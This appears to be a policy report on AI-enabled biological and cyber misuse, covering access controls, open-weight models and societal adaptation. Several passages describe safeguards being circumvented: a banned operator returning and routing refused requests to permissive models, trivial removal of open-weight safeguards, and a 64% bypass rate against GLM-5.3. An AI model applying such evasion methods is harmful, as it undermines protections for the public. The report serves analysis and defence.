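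The best public information about experts' use of AI comes from a company's own records. In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which working scientists used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic doesn't claim that any of them intended harm. Intent is hard to judge in biology because the same findings can help somebody make a vaccine or a weapon. Researchers may not even know the purpose of their own work. Anthropic notes that most of the thousands of scientists in the Soviet Union's secret weapons program thought they were doing basic or defensive research.

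In one case, a safety filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research, planned for a military institute, could have made a virus more dangerous. Investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its service. Anthropic banned the accounts and warned other AI companies and government authorities. The operator was back within days, and later set up the platform to use more permissive models for requests that Claude would refuse.

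In a second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about work on a potential pandemic pathogen. The filters on Anthropic's stronger models limited the researcher to two of the company's weakest ones, and Anthropic judged that the help was limited and mostly clerical. But in a third case, the much stronger Opus 5 drafted an entire grant application in about an hour. The filters allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken a virus, though the findings could also help somebody strengthen one. In the last two cases, which involved toxins with possible medical uses, the filters again blocked little. Anthropic designed them to keep novices from making known weapons, and they can't reliably detect an expert's intent.

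Anthropic also reviewed 30 days of activity associated with institutions of adversarial states. It found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The five cases show that skilled biologists in state-backed programs want to use the best models and that some will go to considerable trouble to get around a ban, but Anthropic doesn't regard them as evidence that an AI-assisted attack is imminent. It concludes that developers should offer the most advanced biological capabilities only to users they have verified. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it would sell the access, but the grant applications do suggest that filtering requests one at a time is not enough.

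### What changes when anyone can download the model

Anthropic could investigate because its models run on its own systems. Starting from one blocked request, it found a network of accounts, their locations and weeks of conversations. It would have seen none of this if the researchers had been running a downloaded model.

Guerra's team at RAND tested several open-weight models and found their capabilities quite comparable to those of frontier models. Removing the safeguards was trivial and cheap, and Guerra considers it within reach of many capable actors. Anthropic's filters confined one researcher to its weakest models, but they would be much less effective if that researcher could download a strong model. Guerra also calls open-weight models a central part of AI research and stresses that the information alone would not get an attacker very far.

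Adler (2025), in *Are We Ready for a 'DeepSeek for Bioweapons'?*, predicted this problem when Anthropic released Opus 4. Adler, who used to lead dangerous-capability testing at OpenAI, conceded that Anthropic might have overestimated the danger, partly because materials might be a bigger obstacle than expected.

Few developers of open-weight models seem to test them in a way that suits a permanent release. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 model families released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one met all the standards the paper proposes, and most met none.

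Laboratory trials are also slow compared with the spread of models. Hong and colleagues started theirs in June 2025 and published the results in February 2026. Open-weight models trail closed ones by four to ten months, so by then they had probably caught up with most of the models in the trial. METR's author proposes running such trials about every six months, but only where a company can still tighten its safeguards after a bad result. To be useful for open-weight models, a trial would have to test the current closed frontier models and finish before the open ones caught up.

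### Why an outbreak is harder to fix than a software flaw

Google can send a repair for a flaw in its browser to every user within days, but a new vaccine has to go through safety trials before most people can have it. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus that causes COVID-19 in January 2020, and the first widely tested vaccines became available that December. That was the fastest development of a new vaccine in history, and most of the world still had to wait months longer.

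AI may help scientists design a vaccine sooner, and one successful design could serve everyone. But AI can't shorten the time needed to see whether vaccinated people stay healthy, and it helps less with manufacturing and delivery than with design.

A single release can also grow into a very large outbreak. Suppose 10 people catch a new disease and the number of cases doubles every five days. If nothing slows the spread, there will be about 10 million cases after 100 days. Health officials will face 640 cases if they notice the outbreak on day 30, and about 41,000 if they notice it on day 60. Computer worms also spread by themselves, but a hospital can wipe an infected computer and restore it from a backup.

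Toxins don't pass from person to person, and many pathogens do so poorly. An attack with one of these would be terrible for the victims but limited in scale, like a bombing. The fear that one successful attack could be catastrophic applies mainly to agents that spread easily between people.

### Defenses that work against any pathogen

Some defenses work even when no one knows which pathogen to expect. Filters, ventilation and ultraviolet lamps can reduce the amount of infectious material in a building's air, whether it comes from a familiar flu or a new pathogen, and a well-fitted respirator protects its wearer against both. Laboratories can also analyze sewage or air samples for any unfamiliar genetic sequence that is becoming more common, rather than testing only for known diseases.

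These measures work best in combination. Suppose each infected person infects 2.5 others on average. Starting from one case, the tenth round of infection produces about 9,500 new cases. If cleaner air prevents 40% of infections, each person infects 1.5 others, and the tenth round produces 58. If respirators then prevent 40% of the remaining infections, each person infects 0.9 others and the outbreak dies out, which neither measure would have achieved alone.

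The percentages are invented, and real buildings would vary widely. Clean air doesn't protect against contaminated food, and respirators only help people who have them at hand and are willing to wear them. Equipping enough buildings would take years. But unlike a stockpile of one vaccine, cleaner air also reduces ordinary infections every winter, so a government can justify paying for it without being certain of an attack.

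Another defense, screening DNA orders, works before an attack. Many laboratories order custom-made DNA from specialized companies, which can check both the customer and the requested sequence. These checks apply whether the customer got help from a closed model, an open-weight model or a textbook, so they can stay useful however widely AI spreads.

Most screening compares orders with lists of known dangerous sequences. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* warns that fixed lists won't be enough once people can easily design new organisms. It describes that ability as well beyond current AI systems, though possibly closer than it seems. According to RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), scientists have since used AI models to design entirely new viruses that infect bacteria, not people. The AI agents that Liu and colleagues tested also beat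 the median expert at a task that involved getting past screening. Companies will therefore need to predict what an unfamiliar sequence does and pay more attention to who is ordering it.

### RAND's layers

In August 2026, RAND proposed nine measures against a large-scale attack, arguing that no single one would be enough. The last column of the table is this report's own assessment.

| Purpose | Measures | If the attacker runs a downloaded model |
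|---|---|---|
| Restrict dangerous information and AI tools | 3 | Much weaker, as published weights stay available |
| Screen products and customers | 1 | Still works |
| Deter through early warning, attribution and rapid response | 3 | Still works |
| Monitor AI use and share warning signs | 2 | Monitoring fails, but suppliers can still share signs |

Each layer also affects some attackers more than others. A lone person with little money may give up if the information or materials are hard to get. A government program can often get around these barriers, so RAND puts more weight on deterring it by making an attack costlier and the people behind it easier to identify. Homeland Security News Wire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* adds that an attacker's dealings with several AI services and suppliers may look harmless to each company and alarming only to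 someone who can see all the dealings, which no organization can do at present.

RAND expects some of the measures to take years, and several would lose their effectiveness if the United States acted alone. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use* (2026) supports some of these measures as practical priorities, including disease surveillance, better tracing of outbreaks to their source, and enforcement of existing controls on materials and equipment.

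### Does biology favor the attacker?

*Asymmetries in Biosecurity* summarizes an earlier RAND analysis, which concluded that wide access to AI does make biological attack more likely. A single pathogen that gets past the defenses could cause a global catastrophe. According to the analysis, defenders' only advantage was that they have more money, better facilities and no need to hide, and this advantage would probably shrink as biotechnology gets cheaper. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argued that existing models could already guide a motivated person. The Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) likewise holds that language models now give meaningful technical guidance throughout the engineering of a pathogen.

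People who emphasize physical bottlenecks can cite past attempts. CNAS (2024) notes that terrorists and apocalyptic groups have repeatedly attempted biological attacks but had limited success because the work is so complex. Aum Shinrikyo failed despite having money and trained scientists. CNAS also thinks governments are unlikely to launch large biological attacks soon, because the weapons are unwieldy and imprecise. The laboratory trial fits the emphasis on physical bottlenecks, and Guerra told Axios (*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, 2026) that most dangerous thresholds "have not yet been crossed".

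The two views are compatible, because the attacker's advantage is greatest after a release and the bottlenecks come before it. The evidence for bottlenecks is stronger, since it includes real attempts and a randomized trial, whereas nobody has seen a modern engineered pandemic. But that evidence is also older, since the historical failures happened without AI and the newest model in the trial dates from August 2025. Anthropic says its tests clearly showed that its 2025 models were far from being able to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but that it can't give the same assurance about its current models.

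Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters to quantify the connection between laboratory skill and risk. Before the trial's results came out, the median forecaster estimated a 0.3% chance that human action would cause an outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. This includes laboratory accidents as well as attacks. Among those who answered again after seeing the results, the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The median would be 0.7% if a later trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it.

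The forecasters thought that a fivefold gain in laboratory skill would roughly double the risk, presumably because the other obstacles would remain. An increase from 0.3% to 0.7% in the yearly chance of 100,000 deaths would still mean 400 more expected deaths a year, and the worst outbreaks could kill far more than 100,000 people. For a repeat of the trial with 2026 models, the forecasters predicted that 7% of the AI group would finish. A result near 25% would suggest that laboratory work was no longer much of a barrier, and that protection would depend mostly on controlling materials and preparing for outbreaks.

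## Can limiting access prevent misuse, and for how long?

Limiting access can delay misuse, sometimes by enough to matter, but it probably can't prevent it permanently. Restrictions on AI models rarely stay effective once a good open-weight equivalent is available. Controls on the materials an attacker needs can keep working for years after that, because a downloaded model doesn't supply materials or a laboratory.

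### The case for nonproliferation

Nonproliferation means keeping dangerous capabilities from untrusted actors. Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang argue for it in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They want governments to treat the most dangerous AI capabilities like the ingredients of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Rival powers have cooperated to control such materials before. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States helped Russia contain its unsecured uranium and chemical weapons because neither country wanted terrorists to get them.

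Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang favor limiting access to a technology when it helps attackers more than defenders and the harm could grow into a catastrophe. They put engineered pathogens and attacks on power and water systems in that group, but make an exception for software that updates often, such as the Chrome browser. This exception fits the evidence that large technology companies have gained most from AI-assisted security. If a technology helps attackers more but the harm stays local, they consider restrictions debatable. If it helps defenders more, they think everyone should have it.

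One of the three pillars of their strategy is compute security, under which governments would know where every high-end AI chip is. Sellers would need a license that identifies the chips and the buyer, and inspectors would visit data centers to check that the chips were still there. A chip can also calculate its location to within tens or hundreds of kilometers by timing signals from known points, so it could shut down if it were in a country where it wasn't allowed.

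Information security means protecting model weights and research from terrorists, and from employees who might leak them on principle. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang don't think companies can keep out the most capable governments, and they expect that trying would drive away the foreign researchers that American companies depend on. They also propose an international ban on publishing the weights of any model with the skills of an expert virologist.

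The third pillar is AI safeguards, which the paper calls AI security. Developers would combine trained refusals, filters, monitoring and identity checks, so that someone who got past one layer would probably face another. A virologist with a legitimate need could still get access after verification.

The argument depends heavily on the premise that a single successful attack could kill thousands or millions of people. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, accepts that premise and also expects terrorists to try. But if the premise is true, any system of controls has to meet a very high standard. Suppose 20 groups would attempt an attack over a decade, each with a 10% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 88%. If controls keep the capability from 18 of the groups, the chance falls to 19%. But if the capability becomes so cheap that 200 groups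 would try, controls that stop the same 90% let 20 groups through, and the chance is 88% again. To bring it back down to 19%, the controls would have to stop 99% of the groups.

### Why a fixed capability gets harder to control

Toner distinguishes two kinds of policy target. A frontier target concerns the best models at any given time. A government that wants to limit how many countries can train such models can focus on a few companies with enormous data centers. A fixed-capability target concerns a set level of ability, such as enough to help a novice attack a power grid. The cost of reaching that level falls over time.

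Misuse is mostly a problem of the second kind, because a terrorist needs only a model that is good enough, not the best one. If training costs fell as fast as in the earlier example of a $1 billion training run, a government could start by watching a handful of companies, but within nine years it would have to watch anyone with $10,000.

Toner compares this to an imaginary history of nuclear weapons in which a bomb needs less uranium every year, and the uranium needs less enrichment. At first, inspectors would only have to track large stocks and advanced enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Inspections would become both more invasive and less effective. Nuclear technology didn't develop that way, but in AI, something that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop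 with a good gaming chip only a couple of years later.

Some people reply that the frontier matters for misuse too, because defenders with the newest models can protect everyone against attackers with older ones. Toner agrees that this can work to some extent. But a patch written by a new model does little to protect a hospital that takes months to install it.

Toner accepts some limits on access, and thinks that keeping new models private for a while is useful and that chip controls are more realistic when they target the frontier. When Toner questions supporters of nonproliferation, many say they want only a delay of a year or two. The main disagreement is with those who want to indefinitely prevent a capability from spreading, which is how Toner understands the proposal by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang.

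### When enforcement costs too much

*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND study, presents an economic model of this problem. People and organizations compare what a capability is worth to them with what it costs to acquire. As the cost falls, more of them find it worth acquiring, even though their intentions haven't changed. A government restricting the capability will tolerate only some of these actors having it, so the number it has to stop grows. The controls fail when stopping the rest costs more than the government can sustain.

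In this invented example, a capability costs $10 million to acquire, and the cost falls tenfold every two years. Each tenfold fall makes the capability worth acquiring for ten times as many actors. The government trusts half of them and spends $1 million a year to stop each of the others.

| Year | Cost to acquire | Actors who find it worthwhile | Actors to stop | Yearly cost of stopping them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
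| 0 | $10 million | 10 | 5 | $5 million |
| 2 | $1 million | 100 | 50 | $50 million |
| 4 | $100,000 | 1,000 | 500 | $500 million |
| 6 | $10,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 | $5 billion |

With a budget of $100 million a year, the controls fail after about two years and seven months. They last seven months longer if the government doubles either the budget or the cost of acquiring the capability, for instance by restricting chip sales to raise that cost. If the acquisition cost fell 13-fold a year, as the cost of running a model of a given ability has recently done, doubling the acquisition cost would add only about three months.

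Cheaper enforcement helps much more. One automated check at a cloud company or a DNA supplier can screen thousands of customers, so the cost of enforcement need not rise in proportion to the number of actors. If it rose only with the square root of that number, stopping 100 actors would cost $10 million instead of $100 million, and the controls would last about six and a half years. Sytsma likewise recommends enforcement whose cost grows slowly with the number of actors.

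Raising the cost of acquiring a capability mainly deters actors who were already close to deciding against it. In year 2 of the example, an increase from $1 million to $2 million would deter the 50 actors who value the capability at less than $2 million. The other 50 would go ahead, and they might include a hostile government or a rich, determined group like Aum Shinrikyo.

Sytsma finds that controls fail only when three conditions hold at once, and that policy can influence two of them, so failure is not inevitable. In the invented example, whose assumptions may not match Sytsma's conditions, controls fail only if the capability keeps getting cheaper, the number of actors who want it keeps growing, and the cost of stopping them outgrows the budget. Demand for nuclear weapons largely did not grow this way. Most states weighed the benefits and drawbacks and decided against them, according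 to Asterisk's *the puzzle of non proliferation*. Demand for AI is more likely to keep growing, because a model that can help a criminal break into a computer is usually the same one that programmers want for their work.

The cost can also drop suddenly as AI spreads, instead of falling smoothly. If somebody published a model with the capability in year 2, the cost might fall from $1 million to $1,000 overnight. By the same rule, 100,000 actors would then find it worthwhile, and stopping half of them would cost $50 billion a year.

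Users can also choose between sources of AI, and RAND's *Buying Time Against AI Proliferation* (2026) examines that choice in a second model. Providers can monitor use of some sources, such as a company's own service, but not use of a downloaded model. A policy that changes the cost of access may steer people toward monitored services, have little effect, or backfire and speed up uncontrolled spread. The operator in Anthropic's biology investigation, who sent refused requests to more permissive models, shows how such a policy could backfire. Tighter rules for closed models will drive some users to a free alternative if it is nearly as good.

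### Whom each control stops

Each control suits a different kind of attacker, and most of them depend on something that a government or company can't control for long.

| Control | Whom it hinders most | Whom it hinders least | How long it might last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | Developers trying to reach the frontier | People who download a model | Years at the frontier, less for a fixed capability |
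| Account monitoring | Novices using closed models | People running their own copy | Until an open-weight model is good enough |
| Managed access | Everyone outside the vetted group | Governments that can steal or copy the model | Usually months |
| Delayed release of weights | People with no other source | Anyone who can use a rival's model | Until another developer publishes |
| Control of physical inputs | Lone attackers and small groups | Government programs | Possibly decades |

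Chip export controls do little to stop a terrorist directly, because running a published model takes far fewer chips than training it did. They affect misuse mainly by limiting the chips available to companies that publish open-weight models. So far a shortage of chips hasn't kept Chinese companies far behind, although China has only about a sixteenth of America's AI computing power, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*.

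American policy on chips has also changed repeatedly. In January 2026 the government began reviewing some sales of H200-class chips to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them (Commey, 2026, *Who Does Withholding Delay?*). Commey points out that chip controls may slow the training of the next Chinese model but can't stop a company from publishing one it has already trained.

**Account monitoring** lets a developer ban people and improve its safeguards, but the developer has to know who its customers are. The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Google supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The Pentagon lists all three companies as having likely ties to the Chinese military. The sales were legal because the restrictions on the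 parent companies don't cover such subsidiaries.

Monitoring also has to catch customers who want access for distillation. According to CNAS (2026), the White House found in April 2026 that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American models. Companies can make distillation more expensive or degrade the results, but RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) argues that technical measures alone are unlikely to remove the incentive. A successful copy may reach people whom the original developer would have banned.

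**Managed access** means releasing a capability first, or only, to vetted users such as defenders. Anthropic did this with Project Glasswing in April 2026, and OpenAI followed with Daybreak in May. Mint's *Futile to resist?* reports that OpenAI later pledged $1 billion to give more defenders its tools and training. In August, more than 100 organizations, including OpenAI and Anthropic, called on AI companies to give defenders greater access, funding and training. Managed access gives a lot of power to the company that chooses the users. Mint also worries that small businesses and public institutions will be left out, and that those who get access will find it hard to change suppliers.

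Developers can continue managed access after the general release by reserving the most dangerous abilities for verified users. This is how a virologist would get help under the nonproliferation strategy. But if an open-weight model has the same abilities, people can use them without being vetted.

**Delaying the release of weights** works only if every developer with a comparable model waits. If five developers each independently have a 90% chance of holding back for a year, the chance that all five do is 59%. Delays have varied widely. Commey notes that OpenAI published the largest version of GPT-2 264 days after announcing the model, whereas Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 after 11 days.

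**Controls on physical inputs** apply whichever model an attacker uses. Governments have restricted uranium and the ingredients of chemical weapons for decades, and suppliers can also check orders for DNA. Sytsma expects these inputs to stay scarce, and therefore governable, after models no longer are, and concludes that the inputs matter more than the models in the long run. The same idea can apply to online crimes such as fraud and ransomware, where criminals have to collect the money and banks and cryptocurrency exchanges can obstruct them. But a hacker who only wants to switch off a power grid may need only a computer and an internet connection, which nobody can keep scarce.

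### Withholding a model can delay the wrong people

A hostile government can steal a model or pay experts to copy it, while a volunteer who maintains open-source software may have to wait for a free version. If a company withholds its model from both, it may delay the volunteer for longer. Commey analyzes this possibility in a model where skilled attackers and defenders each find an adequate substitute after a random time. The average wait is 1/λ years, where λ is the rate at which that group finds substitutes. Someone without access today therefore has this chance of having a substitute after *t* years:

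**chance of having a substitute = 1 − e^(−λt)**

In Commey's illustrative figures, skilled attackers wait an average of about 1.05 years for a substitute for the company's model, and defenders wait about 1.43. After a year, 61% of the attackers and 50% of the defenders have one. If the company had published its model at the start, the remaining 39% of skilled attackers and 50% of defenders would also have the capability.

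That favors publication only if we ignore casual attackers, who can't steal or copy anything. Publication gives nearly all of them a capability they would otherwise lack, and it can't be reversed. Whether publication is better overall therefore depends on how much harm casual attackers would do and how much protection the additional defenders would provide.

Commey compares four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open weights with safeguards come out best in 44% of them, a period of access for defenders followed by publication in 31%, permanent control in 18%, and open weights with minimal restrictions in 7%. These percentages aren't probabilities, and they depend heavily on the range of assumptions. With a wider range, permanent control is best in 32% of combinations. It does best when casual misuse is severe and skilled attackers are slow to find substitutes.

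The result for safeguarded open weights may be too favorable. Commey's baseline assumes that safeguards deter 62% of casual misuse, even though skilled users can remove them. But in Anthropic's tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards at least 64% of the time. Some casual users won't try even a simple technique, so the safeguards still deter some misuse, but 62% looks optimistic for a model like GLM-5.3.

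More than 70 companies backed the argument that open weights equip defenders in the open letter of July 2026. The argument is most convincing where skilled attackers already have something equivalent. In that case, as Commey shows, withholding a model deprives defenders of a tool without depriving those attackers of anything, and is justified only if it prevents enough casual misuse or irreversible harm. Open weights also let defenders avoid mistaken refusals like the ones Hugging Face met.

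Replying for Anthropic, Amodei used the example of a virus that becomes a weapon long before a vaccination program can finish. In the terms of Commey's model, he expects many new attackers, slow defenders and irreversible losses. Those assumptions are reasonable for pandemic pathogens if an AI model can guide a novice through the work, which the laboratory evidence has not yet shown. They are less reasonable for attacks on a browser, because it can update itself within days.

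AI companies' preferences about access are not a good guide to what would be best for society. A company that sells access to a closed model profits from restriction whether or not it makes anyone safer, while a company that wants its model to become a standard profits from publishing it even if misuse harms other people. Commey therefore wants companies to say whom they expect to delay, for how long, and what defenders will do in the meantime.

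### What strict enforcement would cost

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan give three features that make a government intervention extraordinary. It restricts an activity because of expected harm rather than harm that has happened. It limits the freedom of people who aren't responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product a criminal might misuse. And it bypasses the normal process of government, for instance through an emergency declaration. The more of these features an intervention has, the stronger the justification they ask for.

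Restricting access for some users can cut off everyone else too. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all its customers worldwide (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

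The security expert Alex Stamos organized a letter from cybersecurity leaders asking the government to reverse the order. In an interview, *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos* (Hendrix, 2026), he said that Mythos was probably the best model for finding bugs but not in a class of its own. The government lifted the restrictions, and Anthropic restored access on July 1. For almost three weeks, the order had kept the models from defenders as well as attackers. It was precautionary and fell mainly on people who had done nothing wrong, so it had at least two of the three features.

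Kapoor and Narayanan expect restrictions on access to AI to escalate. Nuclear inspectors could concentrate on enriched uranium, but AI has no physical bottleneck as hard to avoid. To keep a capability from spreading, a government would have to restrict open-weight models, then perhaps license closed ones and control what researchers may publish. People would demand the same restrictions on the next powerful technology. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of nonproliferation to say in advance how far they would go.

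*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes narrower limits than the regime Kapoor and Narayanan fear. It would ban the publication of weights only above a high threshold of danger, and it prefers making developers partly liable for serious misuse to licensing them. But the policy could become more intrusive even if nobody votes to extend it, because a threshold that affects three companies this year may affect hundreds once training gets cheaper, and the government would then have to police them all.

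Bostrom considers what it would take to stop every attacker if a technology ever let almost anyone destroy civilization. In his imagined "high-tech panopticon", everyone wears a device around their neck with cameras and microphones. Software examines the recordings for signs of forbidden activity and alerts human officers, who can intervene before an attack. AI could do most of the watching, which police have never had enough staff to do for everyone.

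Such a system might stop an attacker who used a downloaded model, a textbook or no help at all. It would also give whoever controlled it a powerful way to find and punish opponents, and could make a tyranny very hard to overthrow. Bostrom acknowledges this danger and thinks that even building the system without intending to use it would be risky, because a later government might switch it on. Independent oversight and strict limits on who sees the recordings could reduce the danger, but a government that wanted to abuse the system could try to remove these safeguards.

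Pervasive surveillance therefore reduces the risk from millions of individuals by increasing the risk from a few people in power. That could be a good trade only if the risk from individuals were enormous and nothing less intrusive would work. The evidence on AI so far is far from showing this. Most recorded misuse has been crime that societies can survive, and screening materials and improving defenses are still available against attacks that might be catastrophic.

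### What a few months can buy

A control that lasts only a few months can still be valuable if defenders use the time, though critics sometimes treat it as a failure. Kapoor and Narayanan, who oppose strict nonproliferation, agree that testing models before release could give defenders useful time, and Toner wants defenders to make the most of the adaptation buffer.

Commey provides a formula for the chance that a head start works. The chosen defenders have to put their protection in place before skilled attackers find a substitute and before the developer releases the model to everyone:

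**chance of success = μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))**

Here μ is the rate at which defenders finish, λ is the rate at which attackers find a substitute, and τ is the head start in years. The table uses Commey's illustrative average of 1.05 years for attackers to find a substitute.

| Average time defenders need | 4-month head start | 1-year head start | No release at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 5 months | 50% | 70% | 72% |
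| 2 years | 13% | 26% | 34% |

For slow defenders with a four-month head start, working faster would help more than a longer head start. If they cut their average time from two years to five months, their chance of success rises from 13% to 50%. If the developer never releases the model, their chance rises only to 34%, because attackers eventually find a substitute. Fast defenders get most of the possible benefit from the first four months of a head start.

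At recent speeds of patching and installation, a typical repair of a serious software flaw might take about two months. A four-month head start would give defenders time for many of these repairs, but not for replacing a hospital's old equipment. It would cover even less of pandemic preparation, much of which takes years.

A calendar date is therefore a poor measure of whether a delay has worked. Commey recommends tying defenders' head start to results, such as tested patches, protected systems and support for organizations that couldn't otherwise install them. A developer following this advice might release a model early if defenders finished quickly, or hold it back if they needed more time. It would still have to watch its competitors, because the head start ends when any of them publishes an equivalent model.

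## What lets a society withstand capabilities that anyone can obtain?

Once anyone can download a capability, the damage depends on whether computers are patched, whether hospitals have generators, and whether a health agency notices an outbreak in its second week or its eighth. Patching usually takes weeks, so defenders can do much of it in the few months between a capability's first appearance and its general release. Most other preparations take longer, so a society that starts them only after the capability appears will finish too late.

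### Avoid, defend, remedy

Bernardi and colleagues trace harm from AI through five steps: somebody develops a capability, it spreads, somebody uses it in a way that could cause harm, that use causes initial harm, and wider damage follows. Safeguards and limits on access act on development and spread, while adaptation acts on the later steps. Adaptation takes three forms: avoidance makes the harmful use harder or more costly, defense keeps it from succeeding, and remedy limits the damage if it succeeds.

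One example is a terrorist group that uses AI to attack critical infrastructure. Such a group may be more willing to attack than a government because it fears retaliation less. State hackers have already caused blackouts in Ukrainian cities without AI. If the group targets a city's power company, the use of AI is the attempt to break in, the initial harm is the blackout, and the wider damage includes patients whose ventilators stop and homes without heat.

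A society can limit the harm from a cyberattack on a power company through avoidance, defense and remedy. To avoid an attack, countries can agree to trace and prosecute attackers across borders, and better monitoring can expose intruders before they reach anything important. To defend itself, the company can use AI to find and patch its own software flaws, and it can trade warnings with other utilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds network segmentation, which keeps an intruder in the office email from reaching the grid's controls. Remedies include backup power for hospitals, practiced plans for restarting the grid, offline copies of the company's systems, and compensation that spreads the cost.

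The effects of these measures multiply. Suppose the company faces 10 serious attacks a year, 10% succeed, and each successful attack cuts the power for 48 hours. It can expect 48 hours of blackout a year. If avoidance halves the number of attacks, defense halves the success rate, and remedy halves the length of each blackout, the expected total falls to 6 hours. If AI then doubles the number of attacks and triples their success rate, the total rises to 36 hours, which is still less than the original 48.

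Somebody has to choose among such measures and keep revising the choice. Bernardi and colleagues describe a three-step cycle: assess the risk, find and evaluate possible responses, then carry out the best ones and check what they achieve.

Recent tests can help the power company with its assessment. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network that AISI, the British institute, had built to resist attack. They succeeded in every completed run, while an older model had always failed. The newer of the two typically needed about 15 hours and $168. The test was easier than a real attack in some ways, because no security staff were watching the network and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organizations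 to revisit their risk assessments, though it didn't treat the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organization.

The company can then compare responses. Staff who watch the network around the clock would provide what the test left out. Spare equipment would not keep intruders out, but it would shorten any blackout, including one caused by a storm. The evidence for such choices is thin. Bengio and colleagues found little research on how well any of these measures work against AI-enabled harm, and most of their own examples come from older threats.

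Carrying out the plan includes testing it. If a drill shows that restarting the grid by hand takes three days instead of one, the company restarts the cycle with better information. Bernardi and colleagues point out that people can understand a risk, know what to do about it and still not act. Societies took decades to act on smoking after the harm was widely understood.

### When the adaptation buffer opens and closes

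Toner's adaptation buffer is the time to prepare before a dangerous capability becomes widely available. It starts when there is a clear forecast of the capability, which can be before any model has it. In 2025 Toner thought the buffer had already started for AI that helps novices make known pathogens, partly because OpenAI had described its models as on the cusp of this capability. The large laboratory trial later found no clear benefit from models of mid-2025, so that forecast may have been early. An early forecast gives defenders extra time, but people will stop listening if too many forecasts don't come true.

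Toner sees two ways to lengthen a buffer. Limited controls on access can make it end later. Better forecasting can make it start earlier, which is one reason to run uplift trials before a model is dangerous. Forecasting has the advantage of not taking a useful tool away from anyone.

The buffer for Mythos Preview's hacking skills was short. It had begun by April 7, 2026, when Anthropic announced the model and launched Project Glasswing (CPPPE, *The Deferral Trap*). In late June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued a joint call to action. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) took the call to mean that the agencies no longer thought it possible to keep such capabilities from malicious actors. GLM-5.3 came out in August, five to ten weeks after the call. The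 median time to install a patch is about six weeks, so an organization that started patching only after the call may not have finished by then.

A buffer can also disappear for one skill and remain for a similar one. In October, Hacktron's *php2shell* described a test in which a security firm gave five models a working attack on PHP, the programming language behind about 69% of websites whose server language is identifiable, and had them adapt it to one realistic website. Two closed models succeeded, one in about three and a half hours and the other in about six. The open-weight model GLM-5.3 got partway but was still stuck after 20 hours, and two other open-weight models never managed the first step.

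GLM-5.3 did far better at turning published security fixes into attacks. Mozilla publishes the code for a security fix before the fix reaches Firefox users, so anyone can study it in the meantime. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, found that the model could use such fixes to compromise six recent Firefox releases. The attack needed about $1,000 of computing and let them read any file on the computer of someone who merely loaded a web page. Defenders no longer have a buffer against this skill, and their best remaining option is to shorten the wait between publishing a fix and delivering it.

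Toner acknowledges that buffers may be too short. If AI advances very quickly, several new threats might arrive within a few years, together with economic disruption and international crises, and Toner is pessimistic about society's chances in that case. Even a single threat could do enormous damage if the buffer were very short or if infrastructure companies proved too hard to reform. Somebody might also discover a technique that suddenly makes models people have already downloaded much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer at all.

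### What fits into six months

Six months is a reasonable guess for how long the buffer for hacking skills lasts after the first closed model with those skills appears, given the lags that AISI and Barry measured. The table compares those six months with how long some real measures have taken. The buffer for biology might be longer or shorter, because the lag there is less well measured.

| Measure | Time | Source of the time | Head start needed before a six-month buffer opens |
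|---|---|---|---|
| Installing a patch | 43 days (median) | Verizon's latest breach study | None |
| Producing a new vaccine | About 11 months to the first doses | COVID-19, from the published sequence in January 2020 to December | Can't start until someone identifies the pathogen |
| Stockpiling respirators | 18 months | The US health department's March 2020 plan to buy 500 million | 12 months |
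| Introducing a DNA-screening rule | About 18 months | The US executive order of October 2023, whose screening rules were due to apply from April 2025 | 12 months |
| Replacing a health service's old computers | Over 5 years | A British minister's answer to Parliament in July 2019 | More than 4½ years |

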